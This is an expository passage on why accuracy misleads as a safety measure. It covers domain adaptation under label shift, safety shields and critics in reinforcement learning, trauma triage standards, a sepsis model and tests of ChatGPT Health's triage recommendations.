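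Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend this from two classes to any number in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. With perfect alignment and no source error, the target error is at least half the divergence between the label distributions. They conclude that methods that pursue both alignment and low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

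For base rates of 1% and 5%, that minimum is only 0.54%. Counting flags, as above, gives a minimum of 4%, because there are two classes and the classifier must flag the same share of each domain. Both figures measure total error and make the problem look much smaller than the 80% miss rate does.

Experiments suggest that the conflict can matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained a DANN to recognise digits in one collection of images and tested it on another, for four pairings of source and target. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although the collections differ in more than the proportions of each digit. A team without target labels would have trouble telling when to stop training. The experiments measured accuracy over ten digits, so they provide little evidence about what would happen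 to a rare, dangerous class.

### Results from a robot

Chen, Pushp and colleagues (2023) ran a safety-relevant test of domain adaptation in *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction*. Their system labels each pixel of a camera image to show where a ground robot can drive, and they derive its training method from the Ben-David bound. They compared a network without adaptation to one that used domain alignment, which aligns the features as a whole. Their method, CALI, alternates domain alignment with a step meant to align the features of each class. A variant, ICALI, also trains on mixed images that contain more of the classes the network handles badly.

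The score was intersection over union (IoU). For each label, this is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by that number plus all misses and false alarms. In one test, the source data came from a video game and the target data were photographs of real streets.

| IoU on real streets | No adaptation | Domain alignment | CALI | ICALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of nine classes | 34.6% | 36.8% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
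| Road | 38.9% | 52.8% | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Car | 30.3% | 43.4% | 52.3% | 62.5% |
| Person | 16.9% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 17.7% |

Adaptation clearly helped with roads and cars. Domain alignment and CALI both raised the average but did worse on people, the class where a miss is likely to matter most. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features of people already matched well across domains and that further alignment disturbed them.

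Chen and colleagues report only IoU and its average, so we can't tell whether the adapted robots would miss more people. IoU counts misses and false alarms equally. An IoU of 15.5% could come from a network that finds every person pixel and wrongly marks about 5.5 others for each one it finds, or from one that misses about 85% of person pixels and raises no false alarms.

The average can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a second test, between two collections of off-road images, domain alignment raised the mean IoU of five classes from 32.3% to 37.5%. Better recognition of the sky accounts for 4.4 of those 5.2 points, and the score for grass fell.

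CALI then guided a real robot through two stretches of winter forest, each about 30 metres long, at 0.3 metres per second. Chen and colleagues describe the navigation as highly reliable. Two short, slow drives can show that a system works, but they can't establish a low miss rate. The team's own forest images had no labels, so it could compare the methods on them only by eye. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that ICALI's advantage shrinks when class proportions differ greatly between source and target, which they say is usual in real deployments.

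### Remedies without target labels

One response is to drop the requirement that source and target features match exactly. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) treats the difference between them asymmetrically. In the example above, the classifier could flag every dangerous case if the target were allowed to have five times as many cases as the source in the dangerous region. But a team that doesn't know the new base rate also doesn't know how large a difference to allow, and allowing a difference doesn't by itself put the dangerous cases in the right region.

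#### Aligning each class separately

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a better goal, called generalized label shift. Dangerous cases should have the same distribution of features in both domains, and so should safe cases, but the proportions of the two may differ. Any classifier that uses these features then has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both domains. The miss rate measured on source data therefore also applies to the target, which the Ben-David bound does not guarantee.

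If only the base rate has changed, the original inputs already meet this condition. The unadapted monitor keeps its two error rates, and the earlier formula for odds can correct its probabilities. Alignment can only make the monitor worse in this case. It is worth considering when the inputs themselves look different, for example because the camera is new.

Without target labels, a method cannot directly align dangerous cases in the source with dangerous cases in the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source class by its share of the target divided by its share of the source, and align the target with the weighted source. In the example, the weight is 5 for dangerous cases and 0.96 for safe ones.

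The weights depend on the target's base rate, which the team can estimate from the share of target cases F′ that a classifier flags. With two classes, their method amounts to

π′ = (F′ − f)/(1 − m − f),

where m and f come from labelled source data. The cautious monitor has m = 2% and f = 7.5%. It flags 12% of target cases, so the formula correctly gives a base rate of 5%.

This works only if m and f are the same in both domains. Suppose dangerous cases have also become harder to recognise, and the monitor now misses half of them. It would flag 9.6% of target cases, and the formula would give a base rate of 2.3%. The team would mistake the extra misses for a fall in the base rate and give dangerous cases less than half the weight they need.

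Correct weights are not always enough for alignment to succeed. In the one-dimensional example from Zhao and colleagues, each label applies to half the cases in both domains, so both weights are 1 and weighting has no effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment succeeds if each label has its own separate region of feature space and those regions are the same in both domains. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the regions are reversed between domains, and this could be detected only with target labels.

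#### Reweighting by input

A different kind of reweighting suits covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but any given input is as likely to be dangerous as before. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of a disease classifier trained on volunteers in a clinical study and used on the general public. The standard method weights each source case by how common its input is in the target population divided by how common it is in the source population. These weights can be applied to the harm from each error as easily as to the number of errors, so the method can minimise expected harm directly.

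However, Johansson and colleagues point out that the method fails for target inputs that never occur in the source, and that its estimates vary widely when target inputs are rare there. A new kind of danger is likely to be absent from the source or rare in it. When the two domains overlap but their label proportions differ, they found that training only on the source often works better than aligning features.

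Each method depends on something staying the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the most common mistake as naming the type of shift without checking whether the assumed stability is believable. For safety, the assumption to check is usually that dangerous cases still look the way they did.

#### Choosing the share to flag

Scott argues that theorists have made domain adaptation harder by focusing on expected loss, particularly the error rate. He proposes fixing the share of target cases that the system may flag and catching as many dangerous cases as possible within that limit. For example, a team could train a model on source data, rank unlabelled target cases by predicted risk, and flag the top 12%.

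This gives the highest possible recall for that share if cases ranked by risk fall in the same order in the source and the target, even if the risks themselves change. The condition covers a new base rate, a new mix of inputs, or both, and the team doesn't need to know the new base rate. The source must still include every kind of input found in the target.

Perfect alignment also fixes the share of cases flagged, but at the source's base rate, which nobody chose for that purpose. Scott's method lets the team set the share to match the number of flags its reviewers can handle, but it doesn't guarantee a miss rate. If the dangerous share of cases rises to 20% and the system still flags 12%, it must miss at least 40% of the dangerous cases.

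### Labelling some target cases

A team needs some labels from the target domain to check the assumptions behind any of these methods. A modest number can expose a severe failure. About 4% of the cases that the aligned classifier passes are dangerous, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 of them at random should find about 40 dangerous cases. The reviewer should find about one in a random 1,000 that the cautious monitor passes.

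Confirming a low miss rate takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous cases, a team needs to test it on at least 59 of them, with no misses. If 5% of target cases are dangerous, finding 59 means labelling about 1,180 random target cases. If 1% are, it means labelling about 5,900. Checking only flagged cases takes less labelling but doesn't measure the miss rate.

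The labels can also be used in training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors, with weight α on the target. The gap between this average and the true target error is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), and this bound shrinks as α increases. But a large α is unreliable when the target sample is small, so the best weight depends on how much target data there is and how different the domains are. The analysis still concerns total error. With 1,000 labelled target cases at a 1% base rate, only about ten are dangerous, and misclassifying all of them adds at most about one percentage point to the weighted average.

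#### Training on missed dangers

A more direct method is to retrain only on the dangers that the classifier missed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, did this with neural networks that predict whether a simulated system will reach an unsafe state within a set time. One of their systems was a model of a spiking neuron. In each round, they generated 10,000 new starting states, used the simulator to find which ones led to an unsafe state, and retrained the network only on those it had wrongly predicted to be safe. Over nine rounds, they found 31 such cases in total.

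They then tested the network on another 10,000 states:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 13 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9 | 71 |
| Accuracy | 99.78% | 99.29% |

Retraining made the network less accurate on this test, adding 62 false alarms, but it removed all 13 misses. On this test, it therefore reduces harm if a miss is more than about 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm. However, about 55% of the states in an earlier test set for this system were unsafe. If the new test set was similar and only 1% of states in use were unsafe, a miss would have to be more than about 570 times as bad as a false alarm for retraining to reduce harm.

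Phan and colleagues divide misses by all states, including the safe ones, so the false-negative rates they report are lower than the miss rates.

Lowering the threshold achieved something similar without retraining. On an earlier test set for the same system, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.07 cut misses from nine to one and reduced accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. For a pendulum, whose network already missed almost nothing, retraining only added false alarms. A team should therefore try lowering the threshold first, and retrain if the remaining misses score so low that catching them would mean flagging nearly everything.

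All of this took place in one domain, with a simulator that could label any state on request. In a new domain, someone first has to find the dangers that the system passed as safe. Incident reports reveal some of them, but only after harm has occurred and people have noticed the danger. Random checks of passed cases find the others, but slowly when they are rare. If a good simulator of the new domain exists, it can generate many examples of missed dangers, but these are useful only if the real ones resemble them.

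## Shielded reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the earlier examples, the classifier's answers affect which cases reach it later. An agent, such as a walking robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the rule it currently uses to choose actions. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the shield passes a dangerous action that earns a high reward, the agent will learn to choose that action more often.

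Accuracy on a fixed data set can be a poor guide to safety. Suppose a shield is 99.9% accurate on recorded actions, and every error is a failure to block an unsafe action at a doorway that the robot rarely used when the data were collected. If the doorway is a shortcut, a robot that learns with this shield may go through it on every trip. Domain adaptation bounds don't solve this problem, because they compare two fixed distributions, and the distribution of the robot's actions changes as it learns.

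### Computing a shield from a model

Some shields come from an explicit model of the environment, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A program uses the model to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a bad state, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield tolerates no risk. It blocks any action that could lead to a bad state and replaces it with an allowed one. If the model is right, the shield has no misses, because the agent never reaches a bad state, and no false alarms, because the shield never interferes with an agent that was already safe.

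Few real systems can avoid all risk, so engineers often set a limit above zero. Heck and colleagues prove that with such a limit, no shield can keep both guarantees in every environment. Their example amounts to an agent that enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or do something certain to cause an accident, and the limit on accidents is 50%. An agent that is reckless in only one room, left or right, stays within the limit, but an agent that is reckless in both always has an accident.

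A shield that detects a reckless action in the left room can't determine what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking reckless actions in either room interferes with an agent that was within the limit, but allowing them in both lets an agent that is reckless in both exceed it. Whether blocking an action is a false alarm therefore depends on what the agent would do elsewhere, so labels on individual actions aren't enough to determine it.

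Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the worst possible actions on every path it didn't follow, and an optimistic shield assumes the safest. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as a classical one, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Another design starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from a log, keeping each one if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. In the two-room example, it would allow recklessness in whichever room appeared first in the log and block it in the other.

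### Learning a safety critic

When no model is available, a safety critic can estimate the risk from experience. Its training target for an action usually combines any immediate failure with the critic's own estimate for the next step. Unlike a shield with a correct model, a critic has to generalise from the states it has seen to new ones, so it makes both kinds of error.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a typical rule for using the estimates. The controller chooses the action with the highest expected value among those whose predicted risk is below a limit. If no action is below the limit, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk. Both parts of the rule make the controller more likely to choose actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

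### How choosing creates underestimates

Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 5%, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 3.5% on average, and with 100 actions it will be about 2.5%. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate therefore means underestimating its risk on average, even though the critic is unbiased across all the actions.

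Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write this as an inequality. If Q(a) is the true expected cost of action a and ε(a) is an error with an average of zero, then

E[min (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min Q(a),

where both minimums are over the available actions. The bias can then spread, because the critic learns from its own estimates. A low estimate for one step becomes part of the target for the step before it.

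Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in two standard methods for training an agent to keep its costs below a limit. They compared each critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes (complete runs) under the current policy. In several environments, the estimates were consistently too low during training.

The search for reward can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can choose among 50 dangerous shortcuts, all of which earn more than any safe route, and the critic has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent that takes the most rewarding allowed action will then choose a dangerous shortcut about 64% of the time, even though the critic catches 98% of them on average. False alarms don't balance this out, because an agent that can't take one safe route will usually take another.

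Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that a reward critic can tolerate errors as long as it ranks actions correctly. A safety critic also has to get the values right, because the system compares them with a limit. They study agents that learn only from recorded data, where nothing corrects an underestimate of risk before the agent is in use. An agent that can experiment may discover the underestimate, but only by having an accident.

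### Small risks over many steps

Even a very low chance of failure per step becomes large over a long run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an undetected failure, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A shield with this problem can score very well on a test set. If 1% of proposed actions are dangerous, and the shield misses 10% of them but raises no false alarms, its accuracy is 99.9%. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to about 1%, the miss rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.1%, which would raise accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.999%.

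The steps in a real run are rarely independent. If most misses come from one blind spot, some runs will contain many misses and others none, so the chance of at least one miss in a run would be below 63% for the same average number of misses. But the average may rise as the agent learns to exploit the blind spot.

Limits on individual actions can fail in the same way even if the model is exact. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent takes two optional 10% risks and then faces an unavoidable one. Its total risk is 27.1%, although no single step adds more than 10%.

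A shield can catch some of these sequences by looking further ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) tests a shield that estimates the chance of an accident over a fixed number of future steps. It normally allows an action only if the agent could then keep this chance to 5% or less. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In another, it earns rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the final policies' results, averaged over 100 repetitions.

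| Steps considered | Roads: unsafe runs | Roads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the roads, looking 75 steps ahead was no safer than looking six, because the agent commits to a road at the start. In the gravity environment, each extension of the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

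### From fixed caution to measured uncertainty

Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed an early response to underestimated risks, a conservative critic that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours. These estimates most need raising because the policy tends to favour actions that look less risky than they are.

Their threshold also depends on the number of steps. The threshold for an action is (1 − γ) times the difference between χ, the allowed probability of failure per episode, and the recent failure rate, where the discount factor γ sets how much later steps count. With γ = 0.99, a common value, and a limit of 10%, a recent failure rate of 6% gives a threshold of 0.04%, which in effect spreads the remaining four percentage points over about 100 steps. If recent failures exceed the limit, no action can pass, and the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate among 100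 draws. Choosing the lowest estimate again favours underestimates, so the upward push still matters.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average overestimate, so more overestimation lowers the bound. The last term allows for the change in policy. In that term, δ is the limit on the size of each policy update, and ε is the largest average change in expected failures, in any state, caused by the new policy's choice of action. At γ = 0.99 the term is 9,900 × ε × √(2δ). If ε is 0.01, δ must be at most about one ten-millionth to keep the term below five percentage points. The formula explains why overestimation helps, but it may not give a useful guarantee for updates of practical size.

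Pessimistic training can also make an agent too cautious or fail to make it safe. Guo and colleagues tested several methods, including CPQ, which assigns high costs to unsafe actions and to actions outside the recorded data. On a simulated ant, CPQ incurred no safety cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded run. On a simulated cheetah, its safety cost was about 15 times the limit.

Many newer methods add more caution where the critic is less certain. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several critics and see how much they disagree. Guo and colleagues add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics towards the higher of two randomly selected estimates. *SEVI* (2026) instead trains a single network that outputs both a risk and its uncertainty. A separate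 recovery policy can then take over when the combination looks dangerous.

In the earlier example with ten equally risky actions, if five critics make independent errors, adding one standard deviation to their average brings the lowest adjusted estimate back to about 5%, the true risk. With 100 actions, the lowest adjusted estimate would still be slightly too low, at about 4.6%, so the correction has to grow with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

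The benefit of using several critics depends on the critics making different errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The model's predictions were wrong there, but the members of an ensemble trained on the same kind of data hardly disagreed. A safety filter that relied on their disagreement let the car hit an obstacle. A filter that compared the critic's estimates with its training targets also let the car hit an obstacle, because the estimates and targets came from the same mistaken model.

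Cao and Bansal instead compare the model's prediction for each moment with what the camera then shows. Their filter uses recent errors to define a range of plausible next states, and judges an action by the least safe state in that range. When the car reached the slippery region, the errors grew and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. But this can help only if the model makes a visible mistake before the danger is too close. The method guarantees a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the range, but not on how often the car crashes.

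Gao and colleagues also use information from past accidents. Their method stores recently visited unsafe states and adds a cost when the agent comes near similar ones, then reduces that cost if the estimates become too high. It produced significantly fewer violations than standard methods with similar task performance, but the memory can only identify dangers that resemble ones the agent has already met.

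### Two critics with nearly equal accuracy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) directly compares critics. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with a critic that predicts whether the robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over a set number of future steps. Five networks make this prediction, and the system gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. If the predicted safety is about to drop too quickly, the shield slightly changes the robot's action.

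Ju and colleagues compared their critic with their own implementation of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall triggers a protective fall, so it can work with a late warning, and its training labels mark only the last 100 milliseconds of a run as unsafe. The comparison involved sudden pushes on flat and uneven ground:

| | Flat: new critic | Flat: SafeFall | Uneven: new critic | Uneven: SafeFall |
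|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% ± 2.0 | 62.0% ± 2.7 | 58.0% ± 2.5 | 54.8% ± 2.3 |
| Unsafe episodes passed as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes flagged as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

Ju and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so their false positives are dangerous cases classified as safe. On flat ground, SafeFall misses about twice as much danger, but a reader who assumed that "positive" meant "dangerous" would conclude that it misses less.

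Robots trained and tested with each critic in the shield did about equally well when random noise disturbed their actions. When pushed, the robots with the new critic succeeded more often, especially on uneven ground. On flat ground, the critic with slightly higher accuracy missed more danger and led to a less robust robot.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. On flat ground, the two critics' accuracies differ by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in either figure, so they are equally accurate for practical purposes. On uneven ground, where the new critic helped most, its measured accuracy was also higher, though the uncertainty ranges overlap there too.

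The error rates are also inconsistent with the reported accuracy of about 62%. If 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones were misclassified, accuracy would be at least 92%, whatever the mix of episodes. If the percentages are instead shares of all episodes, accuracy would be 84.6% for the new critic and 81.6% for SafeFall, which reverses their reported order.

If the error rates are right as defined, the comparison can still show how a more accurate classifier could do more harm. SafeFall would be more accurate than the new critic on flat ground whenever fewer than about 40% of episodes were unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, SafeFall's accuracy would be 96.9%, compared with 92.6% for the new critic. SafeFall would then avoid about 5.9 false alarms for each extra miss, so it would do more harm than the new critic if a miss were more than 5.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

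But the new critic may have led to better robots for reasons other than its fewer misses. It warned of failures about 0.6 seconds ahead on flat ground, compared with about 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. Its predictions also changed more gradually, which gave the shield a clearer direction for small corrections. The accuracy and error rates don't capture either advantage, because Ju and colleagues calculated them from only the last five steps. To isolate the effect of misses, a test would need to match the two critics on warning time and false-alarm rate, then count the falls.

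The new critic may be cautious partly because of how Ju and colleagues selected its training cases. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so they drew 80% of each training batch from a store of unsafe cases. If 5% of the states encountered in use were unsafe, a critic that fitted such batches perfectly would give a state a 50% risk score when its true risk was only 1.3%, which would help it avoid missing unsafe states.

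### When better predictions make the agent safer

Reducing false alarms can also prevent accidents. Ju and colleagues tested critics that looked different distances ahead and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best when they pushed the robot harder than in training. Looking 50 steps ahead tended to reduce both reward and success, particularly on uneven ground. They attribute this to the critic being harder to train and too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, which made the shield intervene too much. An unnecessary correction changes how the robot moves, which can make it fall.

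In Brorholt and colleagues' gravity environment, by contrast, looking further ahead always made the agent safer. Their shield calculates long-term risk from estimated single-step probabilities, whereas Ju and colleagues' critic has to learn it directly from examples. A longer horizon makes that risk harder to learn, so it can add errors to the critic's estimates even as it lets the agent look further ahead.

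An inaccurate model can also cause needless corrections. Ju and colleagues tested a second version of their critic, which used the simulator's standard physics to predict the robot's next state. In one run on uneven ground with strong pushes, this critic's safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 while the value for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, so the shield changed the robot's actions even though there was little danger. The version that learned the effect of each action directly was more robust to pushes, but the version with the physics model did better when action noise was frequent.

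The clearest case for accuracy comes from Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. They trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten obstacles, with a shield that kept it further from each obstacle than its braking distance, which is mv²/(2F) for mass m, speed v and braking force F. They then changed the vehicle's mass and its braking and acceleration forces without giving the shield the new values.

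With a quarter of the original braking force, the real braking distance was four times the distance the shield used. The outdated shield let the vehicle collide with obstacles, mostly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. When the brakes were stronger than expected, the shield kept the vehicle further from obstacles than necessary. Updating the shield with the correct values eliminated collisions at every setting. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak and gave the vehicle more freedom when they were strong, which helped it reach the goal.

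Here a more accurate shield reduced whichever error the old one was making. Stolz and colleagues ran 500 episodes at each setting, so the collision rate could still be as high as about 0.6% if the episodes were independent. They also had the exact new values from the simulator, whereas on a real vehicle someone would first have to notice that the brakes had worn.

Brorholt and colleagues tested a shield that learns some of these values. It starts with a map of which states can follow each action, without the probabilities. As the agent explores, the system estimates a range for each probability, and it rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The default version assumes the worst value in each range. For example, it would block an action with an estimated risk of 10% to 30% if the limit were 20%, while an optimistic version would allow it.

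In most of the five test environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. An agent with no shield was generally less safe. The adaptive shield achieved this even though the agent ignored it on 5% of steps and chose at random from all actions. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better ones.

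However, assuming the worst did not always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found a route that earned good rewards but was imperfect. It used this route so often that its estimated range of risk narrowed, while rarely tried alternatives kept wide ranges and looked worse under worst-case assumptions. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, even if a safer one existed. An optimistic shield left more room to discover an alternative.

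The average error in the estimated probabilities fell most at the first update and changed little after that. Estimates for the states the agent visited frequently kept improving, but they were too small a part of the model to affect the average much. An engineer who tracked only the average would have missed much of this improvement.

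## Medical triage

A shield either allows an action or blocks it, but triage sorts patients into ordered levels of urgency, so every mistake has a direction (under-triage or over-triage) and a size. Accuracy doesn't measure either, because every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount. Telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor tomorrow is dangerous, and telling them to book an appointment next month is worse. Sending someone with a sore throat to the emergency department mostly wastes time.

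### Direction and size

Several recent tests of chatbots use four levels. In one common version, A means staying at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The expected harm per patient is then

H = Σ s(i, j) × h(i, j),

where s(i, j) is the share of patients who need level i and get level j, and h(i, j) is the harm of that mistake. Four levels allow twelve kinds of mistake, so a single cost ratio r no longer describes them all.

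The triage level that minimises expected harm is often not the one most likely to be correct. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of needing level C and a 30% chance of needing level D, emergency care. C is more likely to be correct, but if an unnecessary emergency visit does 1 unit of harm and a day's delay in an emergency does 10, recommending C has an expected harm of 3 units and recommending D only 0.7.

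Researchers sometimes number the levels from 1 to 4 and subtract the correct level from the assigned one. If the average is positive, the system tends to over-triage. Unlike accuracy, this signed error shows the direction of mistakes, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If one emergency gets a C and one patient who needs a C gets a D, the average is zero even though the system missed an emergency.

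### What trauma care tolerates

Trauma care sets explicit limits for both errors. Ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. The American College of Surgeons' 2006 guidance accepted over-triage of 25% to 50% in order to keep under-triage below 5%. Its 2014 edition narrowed the over-triage range to 25–35% and kept the 5% limit. Iowa's health department sets the same under-triage goal for its trauma programmes. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% under-triage, and that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets these limits with acceptable over-triage.

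Comparing a system with these limits is difficult because "over-triage rate" has two meanings. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* divides the number of patients who got a trauma team unnecessarily by the number who got one, which gives one minus precision. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of patients with minor injuries who went to a trauma centre by the number of patients with minor injuries, which gives the false-alarm rate f. In its Ontario data, over-triage is 12.3% by its main definition and 52.9% as a share of trauma-centre arrivals, so the same system meets a 35% limit by one definition and exceeds it by the other.

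Under the Danish definition, a system exactly at the 5% and 35% limits would take about ten people with minor injuries to a trauma centre for every severely injured person it failed to take there. This ratio shows that the surgeons who set the limits did not regard the two errors as equal, although it is not the cost ratio r.

In practice, however, 63.5% of 37,174 severely injured adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2020 went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Tillmann and colleagues cite evidence that severely injured patients are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours if they go directly to a trauma centre. By their classification, the system made the right choice for 81.5% of all 281,268 patients in the study, while sending nobody to a trauma centre would have been right for 86.8%.

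In 2015, Ontario updated the triage rules its crews used every day. Under the new rules, crews were to act on milder loss of consciousness and smaller drops in blood pressure, and to choose a trauma centre more readily for patients over 55. Misses, or under-triage, immediately fell by 15.2% in relative terms, then rose by 2.4% a year. At that pace, about two-thirds of the improvement would be gone after five years.

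The new rules did not list falls from standing height among older adults as a reason to consider a trauma centre, though Norwegian data suggest that such cases matter. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients arrived at hospital in 2023 without a trauma team to receive them. Of these, 38 died, 37 of them after low-energy falls. A low average miss rate could therefore hide a high one among frail people whose accidents look minor.

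Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of hospital software that detects rare dangers. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a model from Epic, a maker of medical-record software. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospital stays, and the model was right in roughly 80% of stays. A model that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%, but it would have missed every case of sepsis.

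### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The cases covered 30 medical scenarios, each written once with test results and vital signs and once without. The researchers made 16 variants of each case by changing the patient's race and gender, and by writing it with or without obstacles to getting care and with or without a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency. This produced 960 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the correct urgency level for each case, or on two adjacent levels if either was acceptable.

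| Correct level | Responses | Right | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B (within weeks) | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| Either of two levels | 480 | 96.3% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

ChatGPT Health was right in about 81% of responses, although it under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. Only 64 of the 960 responses concerned cases that clearly needed emergency care (D). Its accuracy would have been 84.7% if it had recognised all of those emergencies and 78.0% if it had missed them all, a difference of less than seven percentage points.

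For a given overall accuracy, the limit on the share of emergencies missed is tighter when emergencies make up more of the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89.11% for six language models on vignettes of which half were emergencies. If every error had been a missed emergency, the models would have missed about 22% of the emergencies, so the true share can't be higher than that. The same calculation gives no useful limit for ChatGPT Health, because its total error rate is larger than the share of emergencies in its test.

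#### More information, more missed emergencies

Test results and vital signs made ChatGPT Health more accurate. On the vignettes with a single correct triage level, it was right 54.6% of the time without these data and 77.9% with them. Most of the gain came from patients who could safely stay at home. Over-triage errors fell from 87 to 32, and total under-triage errors fell from 22 to 21. But missed emergencies rose from 15 of 32 to 18 of 32.

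The cases behind that rise involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the patient described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department all 16 times. When the patient also gave laboratory values that met the criteria for the condition, it chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 16 responses, and its explanations often called some of the other values reassuring. Asthma emergencies were missed more often, in 13 of 16 responses with data and 15 of 16 without, so the difference between the two totals is too small to show that extra data generally make emergencies harder to recognise. The results do show that a large gain in accuracy can come entirely from patients in little danger.

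ChatGPT Health also has a separate alert that directs people to a suicide crisis line. In the researchers' tests, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses to the highest-risk scenarios, in which the person had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to scenarios with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Lowering the alert's threshold may not solve this problem, because the alert ranks some of the more dangerous cases below less dangerous ones.

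#### Four vignettes

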